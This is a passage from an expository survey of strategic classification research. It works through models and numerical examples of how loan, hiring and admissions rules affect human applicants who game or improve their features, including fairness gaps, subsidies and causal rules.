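Group A's burden never falls as the threshold rises, so the gap never falls either, and it grows whenever that burden grows. For example, the second lender's applicants had a burden of 0.167 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.563 at 0.75. If another group's burden were one and a half times as large, the gap would be 0.083 at the lower threshold and 0.281 at the higher.

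Both theorems depend on measuring harm by burden, which keeps growing after people have given up. Suppose half of the first lender's applicants pay 0.05 to fake a point of score and the other half pay 0.10. As the cut-off rises from 60 to 70, the gap in burden grows from 0.05 to 0.20, and the gap in the utility of qualified agents grows from 0.05 to 0.10. At 80, the gap in burden is 0.45, but the gap in utility is still 0.10. The theorems are therefore most convincing at the moderate cut-offs a learner would choose.

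### Credit scores of Black and white borrowers

Milli and colleagues illustrate their theorems with FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Their sample has 301,536 scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A borrower counts as defaulting if she was at least 90 days late on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. On this scale, lenders typically require a score of 58 for a prime-rate loan.

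Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so the first theorem's condition on features holds. Milli and colleagues then assumed that raising a score by one point costs a fixed amount α and computed the social gap at every threshold from 0 to 100. The gap widened as the threshold rose, whatever the value of α. It widened faster when they also assumed that a point costs Black borrowers more. They consider this plausible because people can raise their scores by earning more and paying off debt, and Black workers earn less on average.

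The scores and repayment records are real, but the cost function is an assumption, and nobody observed what borrowers spent or whether they tried to raise their scores. With a fixed cost per point, the formula above already guarantees a widening gap, and α only sets its scale. The data contribute the difference between the two groups' scores. The model also treats every gain in score as gaming.

*Credit Access in the United States* (2025) confirms the difference in scores with more recent data. It reports that Black borrowers and people from low-income families get lower scores than others with the same future repayment behaviour, but also fall behind on payments more often than others with the same score. A lender that lowered the cut-off for Black applicants would reduce the first disparity, but the people it newly admitted would default more often than white applicants with the same score.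 The study concludes that removing both disparities requires narrowing the differences in delinquency.

### One rule for two groups

The theorems of Milli and colleagues describe how a given threshold affects each group, but not which threshold a learner will choose when the groups' costs differ. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) answer that question in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* for a learner that must apply the same rule to everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires.

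In the model, people's features before any gaming determine whether they are qualified, and any given change to those features costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. The main example is the SAT, the American university admissions test. Preparation courses raise scores without making students better prepared for university, and richer families can buy more of them. The score at which a student is truly qualified may also be lower for group B, because its members' scores understate their ability.

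A learner that faced only one group could classify everyone correctly at that group's Stackelberg threshold. For the first lender, this is 70 for group A, whose applicants pay 0.05 a point, and 60 for group B, whose applicants pay 0.10. No single threshold classifies both groups correctly. At 65, group A applicants who start between 45 and 50 get loans and will default, while group B applicants who start between 50 and 55 would repay but don't get loans.

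Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A learner never gains by choosing a threshold outside the range between the two groups' ideal thresholds. Within that range, its only mistakes are wrongful acceptances in group A and wrongful rejections in group B, and at either end only one kind remains. The same holds with many features if costs are linear, even when some features are easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues showed that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, but this result fails when the groups' costs differ, because a qualified member of one group and an unqualified member of the other can have the same score.

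Suppose the groups are equally large, scores are spread evenly, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. Then the threshold the learner chooses within the range depends on the shape of the cost function. If each further point costs less than the last, the learner chooses the lower threshold and makes no mistakes about group B. If each further point costs more, it chooses the higher one and makes no mistakes about group A. If every point costs the same, as for the first lender, all thresholds from 60 to 70 are equally accurate, so the lender could choose 60, which is better for qualified applicants in both groups.

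### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

Subsidising group B's costs can hurt some people in both groups and benefit nobody in either, even though the learner's mistakes come from the difference in costs between the groups. Hu and colleagues prove this for a learner that pays a fixed share of what group B's members spend on gaming. The learner chooses the share and the threshold together to minimise its mistakes plus some weight times its spending on the subsidy.

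For example, suppose the first lender uses a cut-off of 60 and counts a unit of money as two thirds as bad as a mistake.

1. At 60, the lender makes no mistakes about group B, but it admits applicants from group A who start between 40 and 50 and will default. A higher cut-off would keep some of them out, but it would also exclude good risks from group B.
2. The lender offers to pay half of group B's costs. Faking a point now costs both groups 0.05, so members of group B can move up by 20 points instead of 10.
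3. The lender can now raise the cut-off to 70 without losing any good risks from group B. It makes no more mistakes, and even after paying for the subsidy its total penalty falls by a third. No other subsidy would serve it better.
4. Applicants from group A have to reach a higher cut-off at the same price per point, and those who start between 40 and 50 lose their loans. Applicants from group B pay half as much per point but need ten more points.

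Suppose Dana, who starts at 60, belongs to group B. She used to get her loan without faking anything. Now she has to fake ten points and pay 0.5 herself, and the lender pays another 0.5. An applicant who starts at 55 used to spend 0.5 and now spends 0.75. One who starts at 50 spends 1 in both cases, and nobody in group B pays less than before.

This happens because the lender sets its cut-off so that the weakest good risk in group B must spend everything the loan is worth to her to reach it, with or without the subsidy. Stronger applicants spend less because they have a head start, but the subsidy reduces the value of that head start by making points cheaper. A head start of ten points saves 1 when a point costs 0.10, but only 0.5 when it costs 0.05.

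The table compares the possible combinations. The subsidy, where there is one, costs the lender 0.05 per applicant, averaged over both groups.

| Cut-off | Subsidy for group B | Accuracy | Utility of qualified agents in A | Utility of qualified agents in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 70 | None | 95% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 70 | Half of costs | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | Half of costs | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

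In Hu and colleagues' main example, scores run from 0 to 1 and each further point costs less than the last. Without a subsidy, the learner sets its threshold at 0.398. With one, it pays about 44% of group B's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. It stops admitting unqualified members of group A but now rejects qualified members of group B who start between 0.30 and 0.348. Anyone who still gets in but has to game to do so pays more than before. For instance, someone in group B who starts at 0.35 spends 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, for an acceptance worth 1.

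The harm can also be tiny. In another example from Hu and colleagues, the learner considers wrongful rejections twice as bad as wrongful acceptances. It pays only 0.6% of group B's costs and raises its threshold from 0.55 to 0.552. Group B gets the same decisions as before, but almost everyone in it who games pays slightly more. Hu and colleagues also consider subsidies that cover a fixed amount of each person's costs instead of a share. Some individuals may gain from these subsidies, but both groups can still be worse off on average.

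Hu and colleagues say that their paradox is not a rare corner case, and their examples don't need unusual populations or penalties. But the theorem proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are. The examples combine a subsidy that pays for gaming, a learner that is free to raise its threshold afterwards, and a difference in costs that had kept the threshold low until then.

### When subsidies help

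In the second and third rows of the table, the same subsidy helps group B. If the lender already uses a cut-off of 70, paying half of group B's costs raises the utility of its qualified members from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves group A's utility unchanged. The effect of a subsidy therefore depends on how strict the learner was beforehand.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious learner can avoid the paradox by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. This works only if the learner keeps the threshold itself unchanged. The lender that moved its cut-off from 60 to 70 gave group B the same decisions as before and still made the group worse off. With the subsidy and a cut-off of 60, qualified applicants in group B gain, as the last row of the table shows. But so do applicants in the group who will default, and the lender's accuracy drops to 90%. The lender would be unlikely to choose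 this voluntarily, so someone else would have to require it or pay for it.

A subsidy is more promising if it helps people become qualified rather than just look qualified. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, which extends an economic model of discrimination in hiring. In their model, people acquire a qualification, such as a degree, if it raises their chance of acceptance enough to justify the cost. The learner then adjusts its rule to the new population, people respond to the new rule, and the cycle repeats.

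Suppose each group has a rule that classifies it perfectly but misjudges a fifth of the other group. Acceptance is worth 0.8, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 2 in group B. The learner puts more weight on accepting qualified people than on avoiding unqualified ones, so it settles on the rule that suits the group with more qualified members, which is group A. Under that rule, 80% of group A qualify. In group B, qualifying raises the chance of acceptance only from 20% to 80%, which is worth 0.48, so 24% qualify. If a subsidy halves group B's costs, its share rises to 48%, while group A's stays at 80%.

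Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough subsidy of this kind raises the disadvantaged group's investment at every equilibrium. However, the advantaged group may lose. In the example, the subsidy creates a second stable outcome in which the learner uses group B's rule, and 80% of group B qualify but only 48% of group A. Liu and colleagues contrast their subsidies with those that pay for gaming. When a subsidy produces more good risks, the learner has no reason to offset it by raising its standard for acceptance.

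*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) points out that real improvement and gaming can also compete. A bank that rejects an applicant can offer her *recourse*, a realistic plan that would get her accepted, such as paying off a certain debt. If she follows it, she becomes a better risk. But if she shares the plan online, others can falsely claim the same features. The bank may therefore prefer to withhold such plans from many applicants, who then face higher costs or turn to gaming.

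Chen and colleagues study subsidies in which a third party, such as a government, pays part of the cost of recourse. They prove that, if the classifier and the published examples stay fixed, a subsidy leads more people to choose recourse and reduces both the extra cost caused by withholding it and the difference in this extra cost between groups. The last two results follow almost directly from the set-up, since a 30% subsidy reduces every recourse cost by 30%. The bank also gains if recourse and gaming both cost more over longer distances and their cost curves cross only once.

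In simulations with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers, strong subsidies narrowed the differences between groups. Weaker subsidies could widen the gap in how many people took up recourse, because only those with low costs, mostly from the advantaged group, could use them. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefits justify the expense. Their classifier is also fixed, so the bank can't respond by raising its threshold, the response that caused the harm in Hu and colleagues' model.

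Subsidies can help without targeting a group. In the model of *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (2023), applicants differ in skill and in their budgets for effort, and everyone gets the same unconditional addition to their budget. Skilled applicants with small budgets use it to put in more effort, which improves their chances. Almost all less skilled applicants already had enough budget for the effort they wanted to make, so they have no reason to do more. The subsidy therefore helps the institution identify applicants whose small budgets had hidden their skill.

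### Agents who don't know which fairness rule applies

Instead of subsidising group B, a learner may give it a lower threshold to satisfy a fairness constraint, such as demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. If the learner announces the constraint and the advantaged group games the classifier in response, the gap in acceptance rates can end up larger than with no constraint. *Partial Fairness Awareness*, from June 2026, proposes a compromise in which the learner publishes a list of constraints it might be using but not which one it has chosen. Agents start with a guess about the constraint, apply repeatedly, and update their beliefs after each acceptance or rejection.

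The paper presents proofs that completely hiding the constraint lowers social welfare (the number of qualified people who get in), and that partial awareness gives higher welfare than full secrecy and a smaller gap than full disclosure. The argument against secrecy is weaker than it looks, because the proof subtracts wrongly rejected people from both groups when only group A should have them. It assumes that group A's true threshold is above the standard one and group B's is below it, and that agents who don't know this all aim for the standard threshold. Members of group A then fall short, while members of group B get in with more effort than they needed. In this model effort can also make people better qualified, so the extra effort in group B may even raise welfare. Whether secrecy lowers welfare overall therefore depends on the size of the groups and on how much their effort improves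 them.

The case for partial awareness rests mainly on simulations with three real datasets and one artificial one. In these, partial awareness produced a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full disclosure, with similar or higher welfare. But the agents were simulated, and the advantage may not last, because partial awareness becomes the same as full disclosure once agents learn which constraint applies. The paper proves that they eventually do, as long as the listed constraints lead to noticeably different decisions.

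The paper's numbers fit this. As agents learned the rule, more qualified people got in, but the gap in acceptance rates between the groups widened. Between the 5th and the 40th round, welfare rose from 0.545 to 0.573 when agents learned slowly and from 0.561 to 0.597 when they learned fast. The gap rose from 0.170 to 0.188 with slow learning and from 0.182 to 0.196 with fast learning. The main comparison with full disclosure also stopped after 40 rounds, and its learning rate was a fifth of the slowest rate here, so agents had little time to learn the rule.

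## When can the learner and the agents both gain?

The trade-off between accuracy and burden depends on assuming that agents want to be accepted whether or not they qualify, and that their effort never changes whether they qualify. If either assumption fails, the learner and the agents can both gain, but only under further conditions.

### Agents who want a correct prediction

Users of a film recommender want correct predictions, so they may edit their profiles to make the predictions match what they believe are their true labels. In a simple version of this model, Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that each user's belief is wrong with probability ε.

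Call a user *reachable* if she could switch the classifier's prediction at a cost she would accept. Once reachable users have responded, the system predicts whatever each of them believes, so it is wrong about them with probability ε. Everyone else keeps the original prediction. The error is therefore

error = P(not reachable and misclassified) + ε · P(reachable).

The learner gains from these responses if this error is lower than that of the best classifier on unmodified features.

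For example, suppose the best classifier is wrong about 20% of users when nobody responds. With another classifier, 70% of users are reachable, and it misclassifies 10% of the rest, or 3% of all users. Let ε be the rate at which users are wrong about themselves. If ε is 15%, the error after users respond is 13.5%, and the learner gains. If ε is 30%, the error rises to 24%, and the learner loses. If ε is only 5%, the error falls to 6.5%, but users would do better to ignore the system. Levanon and Rosenfeld prove that the predictions beat users' own judgement only if the classifier's error rate among unreachable users, here 10%, is below ε. In this example, both sides benefit only when ε is between 10% and about 24%.

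Even then, users may lose more by changing their features than they gain from better predictions. With ε at 15%, the share of correct predictions rises from 80% to 86.5%, an average gain of 0.065 per user if a correct prediction is worth 1. If a quarter of users change their features and lose 0.4 on average by doing so, the average loss across all users is 0.10. The task still counts as incentive-aligned because the definition depends only on errors. Some users are also mistaken about their own taste, and the changes they make replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

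Shared goals also don't make the classifier easy to train. A common method for training linear classifiers picks the boundary with the widest *margin*, the distance to the nearest data point. But users who respond move only as far as they must, so they stop exactly on the boundary. Every classifier that makes anyone move therefore has a margin of zero, and the margin can't be used to separate good classifiers from bad ones. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure distances from users' original features and allow for how far each user would move. Their method needed fewer examples than the uncorrected one on easy artificial data, and the uncorrected method never reached the best accuracy on harder data.

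They also simulated a recommender using real data on 290 shoppers, each of whom had rated 40 coats. The simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions fitted coats they already knew. When each shopper knew 24 coats, the new method improved accuracy by 6.4% over standard training, and knowing 12 coats was enough for most of this gain. The gain was smaller when shoppers' measure of fit differed from the one built into the system. The operator therefore has a reason to explain to users how the system works, which a lender worried about gaming may not have.

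### Rewarding effort that changes the outcome

Loan and job applicants want to be accepted. The learner and the agents can still have a common interest if the effort that gets people accepted also makes them qualified. But the learner observes only features, and different kinds of effort can produce the same features.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) illustrate the problem with the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student can divide a fixed number of hours among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework from the internet. Studying raises both scores, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

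Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score and copying the fastest way to raise the homework score, but the teacher can get the student to study by counting both toward the grade. If each counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade, so the student cheats.

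If studying adds only 1 point to each score, no weights will work, because the student can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the agent can't replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort that gives features at least as good, some weighted sum of the features will induce the desired effort, and the learner can compute the weights efficiently. More complicated rules can't achieve anything further, as long as they never penalise better features.

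The model defines desirable effort from the evaluator's point of view, and such effort may not be in the agent's interest. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the concern that families may avoid services they need if a child welfare risk score counts the use of food stamps or public housing against them.

The evaluator must also know what each kind of effort does, which Miller and colleagues argue is causal knowledge. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule leads to improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but to gaming if better engineers are just more likely to contribute. Data on past applicants may look the same in both cases.

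Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that lead to improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because a method that could always find such a rule could also be used to work out the causal structure. This applies even to earlier work that doesn't mention causality, such as Haghtalab and colleagues' (2020) search for the classifier that produces the most improvement across a population. It also applies to the theorem that accuracy and burden rise together, because constructing costs that satisfy its condition requires the same causal knowledge.

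A learner can't avoid this by rewarding only features that cause the outcome. A coding-test score doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if practising is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based on the score alone will still produce better engineers. The learner therefore needs to know how hard different changes are for agents, as well as what effects those changes have. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to agents who don't fully know the rule or the causal structure, and finds that suitable rules are hard to compute even when agents know both.

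### A lender that relies on causes

Agents may not be better off when a learner encourages improvement, since improving also takes effort. Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026) study this question in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They distinguish *causal features*, which affect the outcome, from *spurious features*, which correlate with it only because of something the learner can't observe. For a loan, income might be causal, while education might be spurious, predicting repayment only because people from wealthier backgrounds tend to be more educated and to repay more often.

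In one of their examples, put in terms of loans, applicants' incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half the applicants have a hidden advantage and will repay if their income is at least −0.5. The others will repay if their income is at least 0. Applicants with the advantage tend to have more education. A loan is worth 0.5, and raising income by one unit costs 1, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.5.

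A lender that ignores applicants' responses uses both income and education, because education helps predict the hidden advantage. A lender that anticipates those responses can do better with income alone. If it requires an income of 0, everyone who starts at −0.5 or above either meets the requirement already or raises their income to meet it, and will repay. Those who start lower don't raise their income and would default if they got a loan, so the lender makes no mistakes.

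Góis and colleagues prove that such a perfect causal rule exists when three main conditions hold:

- The causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome, and better causal features never make it worse.
- The hidden factor matters only within a limited range of the causal features.
- Agents value acceptance enough to cross that range.

The rule also remains perfect if agents later become willing to spend more, whereas a rule that uses spurious features may then accept more agents who game it. So the learner has a selfish reason to reward causal features. In this example, however, the best linear rule uses education if agents are willing to spend less than a third of a unit.

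When outcomes are partly random, no rule is perfect, and ignoring spurious features loses information. But Góis and colleagues show that the loss of a causal rule trained on historical data stays within a fixed limit after agents respond, while the loss of a rule that uses all features has no such limit. In their simulations, the causal rule did much better when the spurious feature was easy to change and slightly worse when it was hard to change.

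### Why agents lose in the short term

To compare the agents' welfare under the two rules, Góis and colleagues give each agent the utility

b · (accepted) − (cost of changing features) − L · (accepted but fails),

where b is the benefit of acceptance and L is the later loss from an undeserved acceptance, such as losing a home after defaulting on the mortgage. The learner wants accurate decisions, and may also prefer correct acceptances to correct rejections, because a bank needs good borrowers and a university needs good students.

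In the short term, L is zero. Góis and colleagues prove that agents then lose on average when a learner that had ignored their responses starts to anticipate them, provided the learner cares only about accuracy and can choose from a flexible set of rules. The argument starts from the four things that can happen when an agent changes her features to get accepted:

- An unqualified agent becomes qualified. The learner would have been right to reject her and is now right to accept her, so its accuracy doesn't change.
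- A qualified agent whom the rule would have rejected gets in, which corrects a mistake.
- An unqualified agent gets in without becoming qualified, which creates a mistake.
- A qualified agent becomes unqualified and gets in, which replaces one mistake with another.

Only the second and third give the learner a reason to change its rule, and both make it stricter. The learner has reason to raise the requirement because of gaming, and because it can ask for more than it needs and rely on qualified agents to make the effort. Under the stricter rule, fewer agents get in, and those who have to work to get in must do more. If only acceptance and the work it takes count, agents are worse off. The conflict in the theorem of Milli and colleagues therefore persists in the short term even when effort is real.

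### How bad must a false positive be?

Agents can gain in the long term because the stricter rule prevents undeserved acceptances. The learner's switch between rules affects four groups of agents. In the table, Δc is the change in what an agent spends, which is negative if she gives up.

| What happens to the agent | Share of agents | Change in her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accepted with the same outcome, but pays more | (any) | −Δc |
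| Moves from gaming to improvement | p | L − Δc |
| Loses a deserved acceptance | q | −b − Δc |
| Loses an undeserved acceptance | r | L − b − Δc |

Let C be the average of Δc over all agents. Multiplying each change by the group's share and adding up gives

average change = L(p + r) − b(q + r) − C.

Agents therefore gain on average if

L > [C + b(q + r)] / (p + r).

For example, suppose acceptance is worth 0.3 and the average extra cost is 0.02. Suppose also that 20% of agents move from gaming to improvement, 2% lose a deserved acceptance and 10% lose an undeserved one. The bound is then (0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12) / 0.30, or about 0.19.

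This is less than the benefit of 0.3, so agents can gain on average even if an undeserved acceptance is still worth something to the person who gets it. Rearranging the formula shows that the bound is below b whenever bp is greater than C + bq. That is, the benefit of acceptance multiplied by the share of agents who improve must exceed the extra spending plus what agents lose in deserved acceptances. Undeserved acceptances do not affect this condition.

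Some agents can lose a lot even when the average agent gains. If L is 0.25 in this example, the average agent gains 0.019, but each agent who loses a deserved acceptance is 0.3 worse off, before counting any effort she saves.

In the income example, the lender that ignores applicants' responses accepts 87% of them, and 16% of all applicants get a loan and default. The lender that anticipates responses accepts 75%, and nobody defaults. Before default losses are subtracted, the average applicant's utility is about 0.38 under the first rule and 0.31 under the second. Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants prefer the second rule if a default lowers their utility by more than about 0.43, which is again less than the loan is worth.

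About 10% of applicants in this example default under the first rule and repay under the second. Another 6% default under the first and get no loan under the second. But a further 6%, who have the hidden advantage, would have raised their incomes enough to repay under the first rule. They cannot meet the second rule, even though it is designed around improvement, so they make no effort and stay unqualified.

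Real effort doesn't guarantee a low bound either. The second lender in the earlier worked example raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, with a loan worth 1 and total spending unchanged. If labels are fixed, 9.4% of applicants lose a deserved loan and 15.6% lose an undeserved one, so the bound is 0.25 / 0.156, or 1.6. Applicants gain only if defaulting is considerably worse for them than never getting the loan. If effort instead raises applicants' chance of repaying, the stricter threshold makes those who start between 0.5 and 0.75 better borrowers, but those between 0.25 and 0.5, who used to improve to reach the old threshold, give up. Only about 3% of applicants go from defaulting to repaying, while 12.5% lose a deserved loan and 12.5% lose an undeserved one. The bound is again 1.6, while the lender's accuracy rises from 72% to 78%.

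Góis and colleagues also ran simulations with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a benefit of 0.3. When the learner cared only about accuracy, agents gained once L passed a minimum, as the formula predicts. When the learner also preferred correct acceptances to correct rejections, a learner that ignored agents' responses accepted more people who would fail, whereas one that anticipated responses could get more correct acceptances by encouraging improvement. Agents with a high L preferred the learner that anticipated responses, while those with a low L cared mainly about how many people were accepted. When the preference for correct acceptances was very strong, both learners chose the same rule, so anticipating responses made no difference. The researchers found the same pattern using real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, but they generated the hidden factor and the outcomes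 and simulated the responses, so these results test the mathematics and not how borrowers behave.

### Short-sighted agents with long-term welfare

The agents' welfare in this argument includes the loss L, but the agents in the model don't consider L when they choose what to do. They compare only the benefit of acceptance with the cost of getting it.

The result depends on this mismatch. Suppose an applicant foresees the loss from defaulting and knows how much income she needs to avoid it. Under the lenient rule, she can still raise her income to the level the strict rule would require and get the loan, or turn down a loan that would harm her. The lenient rule accepts everyone the strict rule accepts, so she keeps every option she would have under the strict one. The strict rule therefore can't make her better off, and agents can gain from it only when it stops them from making a mistake.

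The best reply is that people do make this mistake, and not only because they are impatient. An applicant may not recognise one of the factors that affect whether she repays. A lender with thousands of repayment records may know better than she does what income makes a loan safe, and in that case its cut-off protects her from a risk she couldn't see. Levanon and Rosenfeld's framework allows for this because agents act on their perceived utility, which may differ from their true utility. We can therefore consistently use perceived utility to predict behaviour and true utility to measure welfare.

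This reply makes sense of the model, but the gain then depends on how often applicants misjudge their prospects and how much a default harms them, and Góis and colleagues assume both. A lender that estimated L itself would also benefit from a high estimate, because it would justify the strict rule the lender already prefers. And if applicants only lack information, the lender could tell them what income makes a loan safe and let them decide.

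### Agents who see only part of the rule

The income example also assumes that applicants know exactly what the lender requires. Xie and Zhang drop this assumption. An agent with *information level* K knows the first K derivatives of the rule at her own position and uses them to estimate the rest of the rule. The applicants for the junior post, who overshot the peak in fitness, knew only the slope (K = 1). If they had also known the curvature (K = 2), they could have worked out the whole rule. They would have moved from 0.40 to 0.48 instead of 0.80, and their fitness would have risen from 0.96 to almost 1.

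Xie and Zhang ask when one rule can be best for three parties at once: the learner, who wants accuracy; society, which wants agents to improve and none to get worse; and the agents, who want the rule not to underestimate them. Their theorem states that this is guaranteed, for every population and every cost function, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The true probability of being qualified is a polynomial in the features, of degree K or less.
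- The learner is able to use that true probability as its rule.

The learner then publishes an accurate rule, and agents can reconstruct it from what they see. Neural networks are generally not polynomials, so agents with only local information will misjudge them. The second condition can also fail on its own. For example, if the company hiring for the junior post can use only a straight-line rule, a rising line helps applicants below the peak but makes those above it worse.

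Reconciling the learner's goal with the agents' requires only the second condition, since an accurate rule underestimates nobody, while reconciling it with society's requires both. A rule that produces the most improvement also avoids harming anyone if each agent's estimate of the rule points her in a direction that truly makes her more qualified. A particular population may still avoid conflict when the conditions fail, because the theorem concerns only guarantees that hold for every population.

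The theorem's two conditions are also not enough to align the learner with society, because a steeper rule can produce more improvement than an accurate one. Suppose an agent's chance of being qualified is x/2, and moving from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)². Under the accurate rule, an agent who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.65, and her chance rises from 20% to 32.5%. If the learner uses x as its rule instead, she moves to 0.9, and her chance rises to 45%. This rule is better for society but less accurate, because it overestimates everyone's chance of being qualified. The learner and society therefore prefer different rules even though both conditions hold. Preventing this would require limiting how steep a rule can be.

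Xie and Zhang also developed a training method that adds penalties for low improvement, for agents who get worse and for underestimation. Using simulated agents, they compared it with ordinary training and with methods that address only some of these goals. Higher is better in every column.

| Data | Training method | Accuracy | Social welfare | Agent welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.09 | −0.22 |
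| Artificial | All three goals | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Californian incomes | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Californian incomes | All three goals | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.21 |

On the artificial data, all three measures rose. On the income data, agents improved much more, but the rule also underestimated them more. On a third dataset, of German borrowers, the method underestimated agents half as much as competing methods did, but lowered accuracy from about 0.78 to 0.74. The accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gains in social welfare on the first two datasets are large.

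These gains may not be gains in agents' utility, because none of the three measures subtracts the effort agents put in, and people who improve more have probably worked harder. The simulation also treats every change in features as real improvement, so gaming can't occur in it.

### What the learner must know before deployment

A learner that wants to encourage improvement has to predict how its rule will change outcomes, but it sees the new outcomes only after deploying the rule. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) study what the learner needs to know in advance. Most importantly, it needs to know the *outcome law*, the probability that someone with given features is qualified. They assume that this law stays the same after agents respond, so a loan applicant who raises her features to a certain level is as likely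 to repay as people who were already at that level.

In one model, the outcome law depends on a weighted sum of the features, and changing each feature has a fixed cost per unit. Agents change only the feature that raises their score at the lowest cost, and they stop at the decision boundary. The learner estimates the outcome law from past data and uses it to simulate the effect of each rule it considers. For example, if changing a feature raises an applicant's chance of repaying from 40% to 70%, half of the people like her who would have defaulted will now repay.

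The limit they prove on the learner's error includes a term for the largest mistake in the estimated law anywhere agents could move. Keeping this term small is hard because agents may move to combinations of features that were rare in the past data. Justifying the assumption that the law stays fixed is even harder, because it requires the kind of causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues showed to be hard to obtain. For example, an admissions office that estimated the law from data on books in the home would count additional books as an improvement even if nobody read them.

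Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on real data with simulated responses and outcomes. The table compares it with ordinary training and with a method that treats all effort as gaming. Each cell gives the error rate after agents responded, then the number of agents who became qualified.

| Data | Ordinary | Treats effort as gaming | Anticipates improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 62.4%, 153 | 15.5%, 128 | 15.8%, 104 |
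| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 38.9%, 35 | 32.5%, 17 | 22.0%, 47 |
| Law school | 5.3%, 31 | 30.1%, 9 | 4.7%, 41 |
| ACS Income | 40.6%, 1,330 | 19.5%, 725 | 6.4%, 2,310 |

On three of these four datasets, anticipating improvement produced the fewest errors and the most newly qualified agents. On the Adult data, it did slightly worse on both measures than treating effort as gaming. The outcomes in these tests follow the law that the method assumes, so the tests show what a learner can gain if that assumption is right. They don't measure agents' utility.

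For a learner that can't estimate the outcome law, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best rule against gaming is at least as accurate as the best rule that ignores responses, even when agents' effort really improves their outcomes. For example, when the second lender raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, it rejects applicants between 0.25 and 0.5, who would have improved only to even odds of repaying. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 now improve to 0.75, and the lender is more accurate about both groups. The theorem concerns ideal rules, and the law school results show that a trained rule can fall well short of the ideal. But the theorem gives an uncertain learner a reason to choose the strict rule. Under that rule, the second lender's applicants lose unless a default costs them at least 1.6 times what the loan is worth.

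Knowing the outcome law can make the learner stricter, even with a single feature. Shrivastava and colleagues state that, in this case, the best threshold for a learner that anticipates improvement is never higher than the best threshold against gaming, but an example shows otherwise. Suppose nearly all of the second lender's applicants start at 0.6, with a few spread evenly over the rest of the scale. The best threshold against gaming is still 0.75. But if effort really improves repayment, applicants at 0.6 can still just reach a threshold of 0.84, and they then repay 84% of the time instead of 75%. The lender gains accuracy, while each of these applicants spends 0.96 instead of 0.60 on a loan worth 1.

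## What happens when predictions reshape a whole population?

When an employer hires on the basis of a test, its standard influences over time how many people learn the job, and therefore how skilled later applicants are. The employer can keep retraining its rule on new data until the rule is stable, or it can anticipate how workers will respond and choose the optimal rule, which by definition serves the employer at least as well as the stable one. Whether the optimal rule also serves the workers depends on how one measures their welfare and on how strict the stable rule was.

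### Two employers and a noisy test

In *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) compare the two approaches using a 1993 model of hiring by the economists Coate and Loury.

1. A worker can become skilled by paying a training cost, which differs from person to person. G(t) is the share of workers whose cost is at most t.
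2. The employer can't observe skill, so it gives applicants a test with a score X. Skilled workers tend to score higher, but the test is noisy.
3. The employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold θ and pays them a wage w.
4. A skilled hire brings the employer a gain of p₊, and an unskilled hire costs it p₋.

A worker can improve her expected score only by becoming skilled, so there is no gaming in this model. Training raises her chance of getting the job, and she trains if the wage multiplied by this increase is more than her cost. The share of workers who train is therefore

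π(θ) = G(w · [P(X > θ | skilled) − P(X > θ | unskilled)]).

Nobody trains if the employer hires everyone or hires no one, because skill then makes no difference. The incentive is strongest at some threshold in between. The employer's utility is

U(θ) = p₊ · π(θ) · P(X > θ | skilled) − p₋ · (1 − π(θ)) · P(X > θ | unskilled).

An employer that only retrains its classifier takes the current share of skilled workers, π, as given and chooses the best threshold, θ, for that share. Its policy is stable when that threshold leads the same share of workers to become skilled. An employer that anticipates how workers will respond chooses θ to maximise U(θ), including the effect of θ on π.

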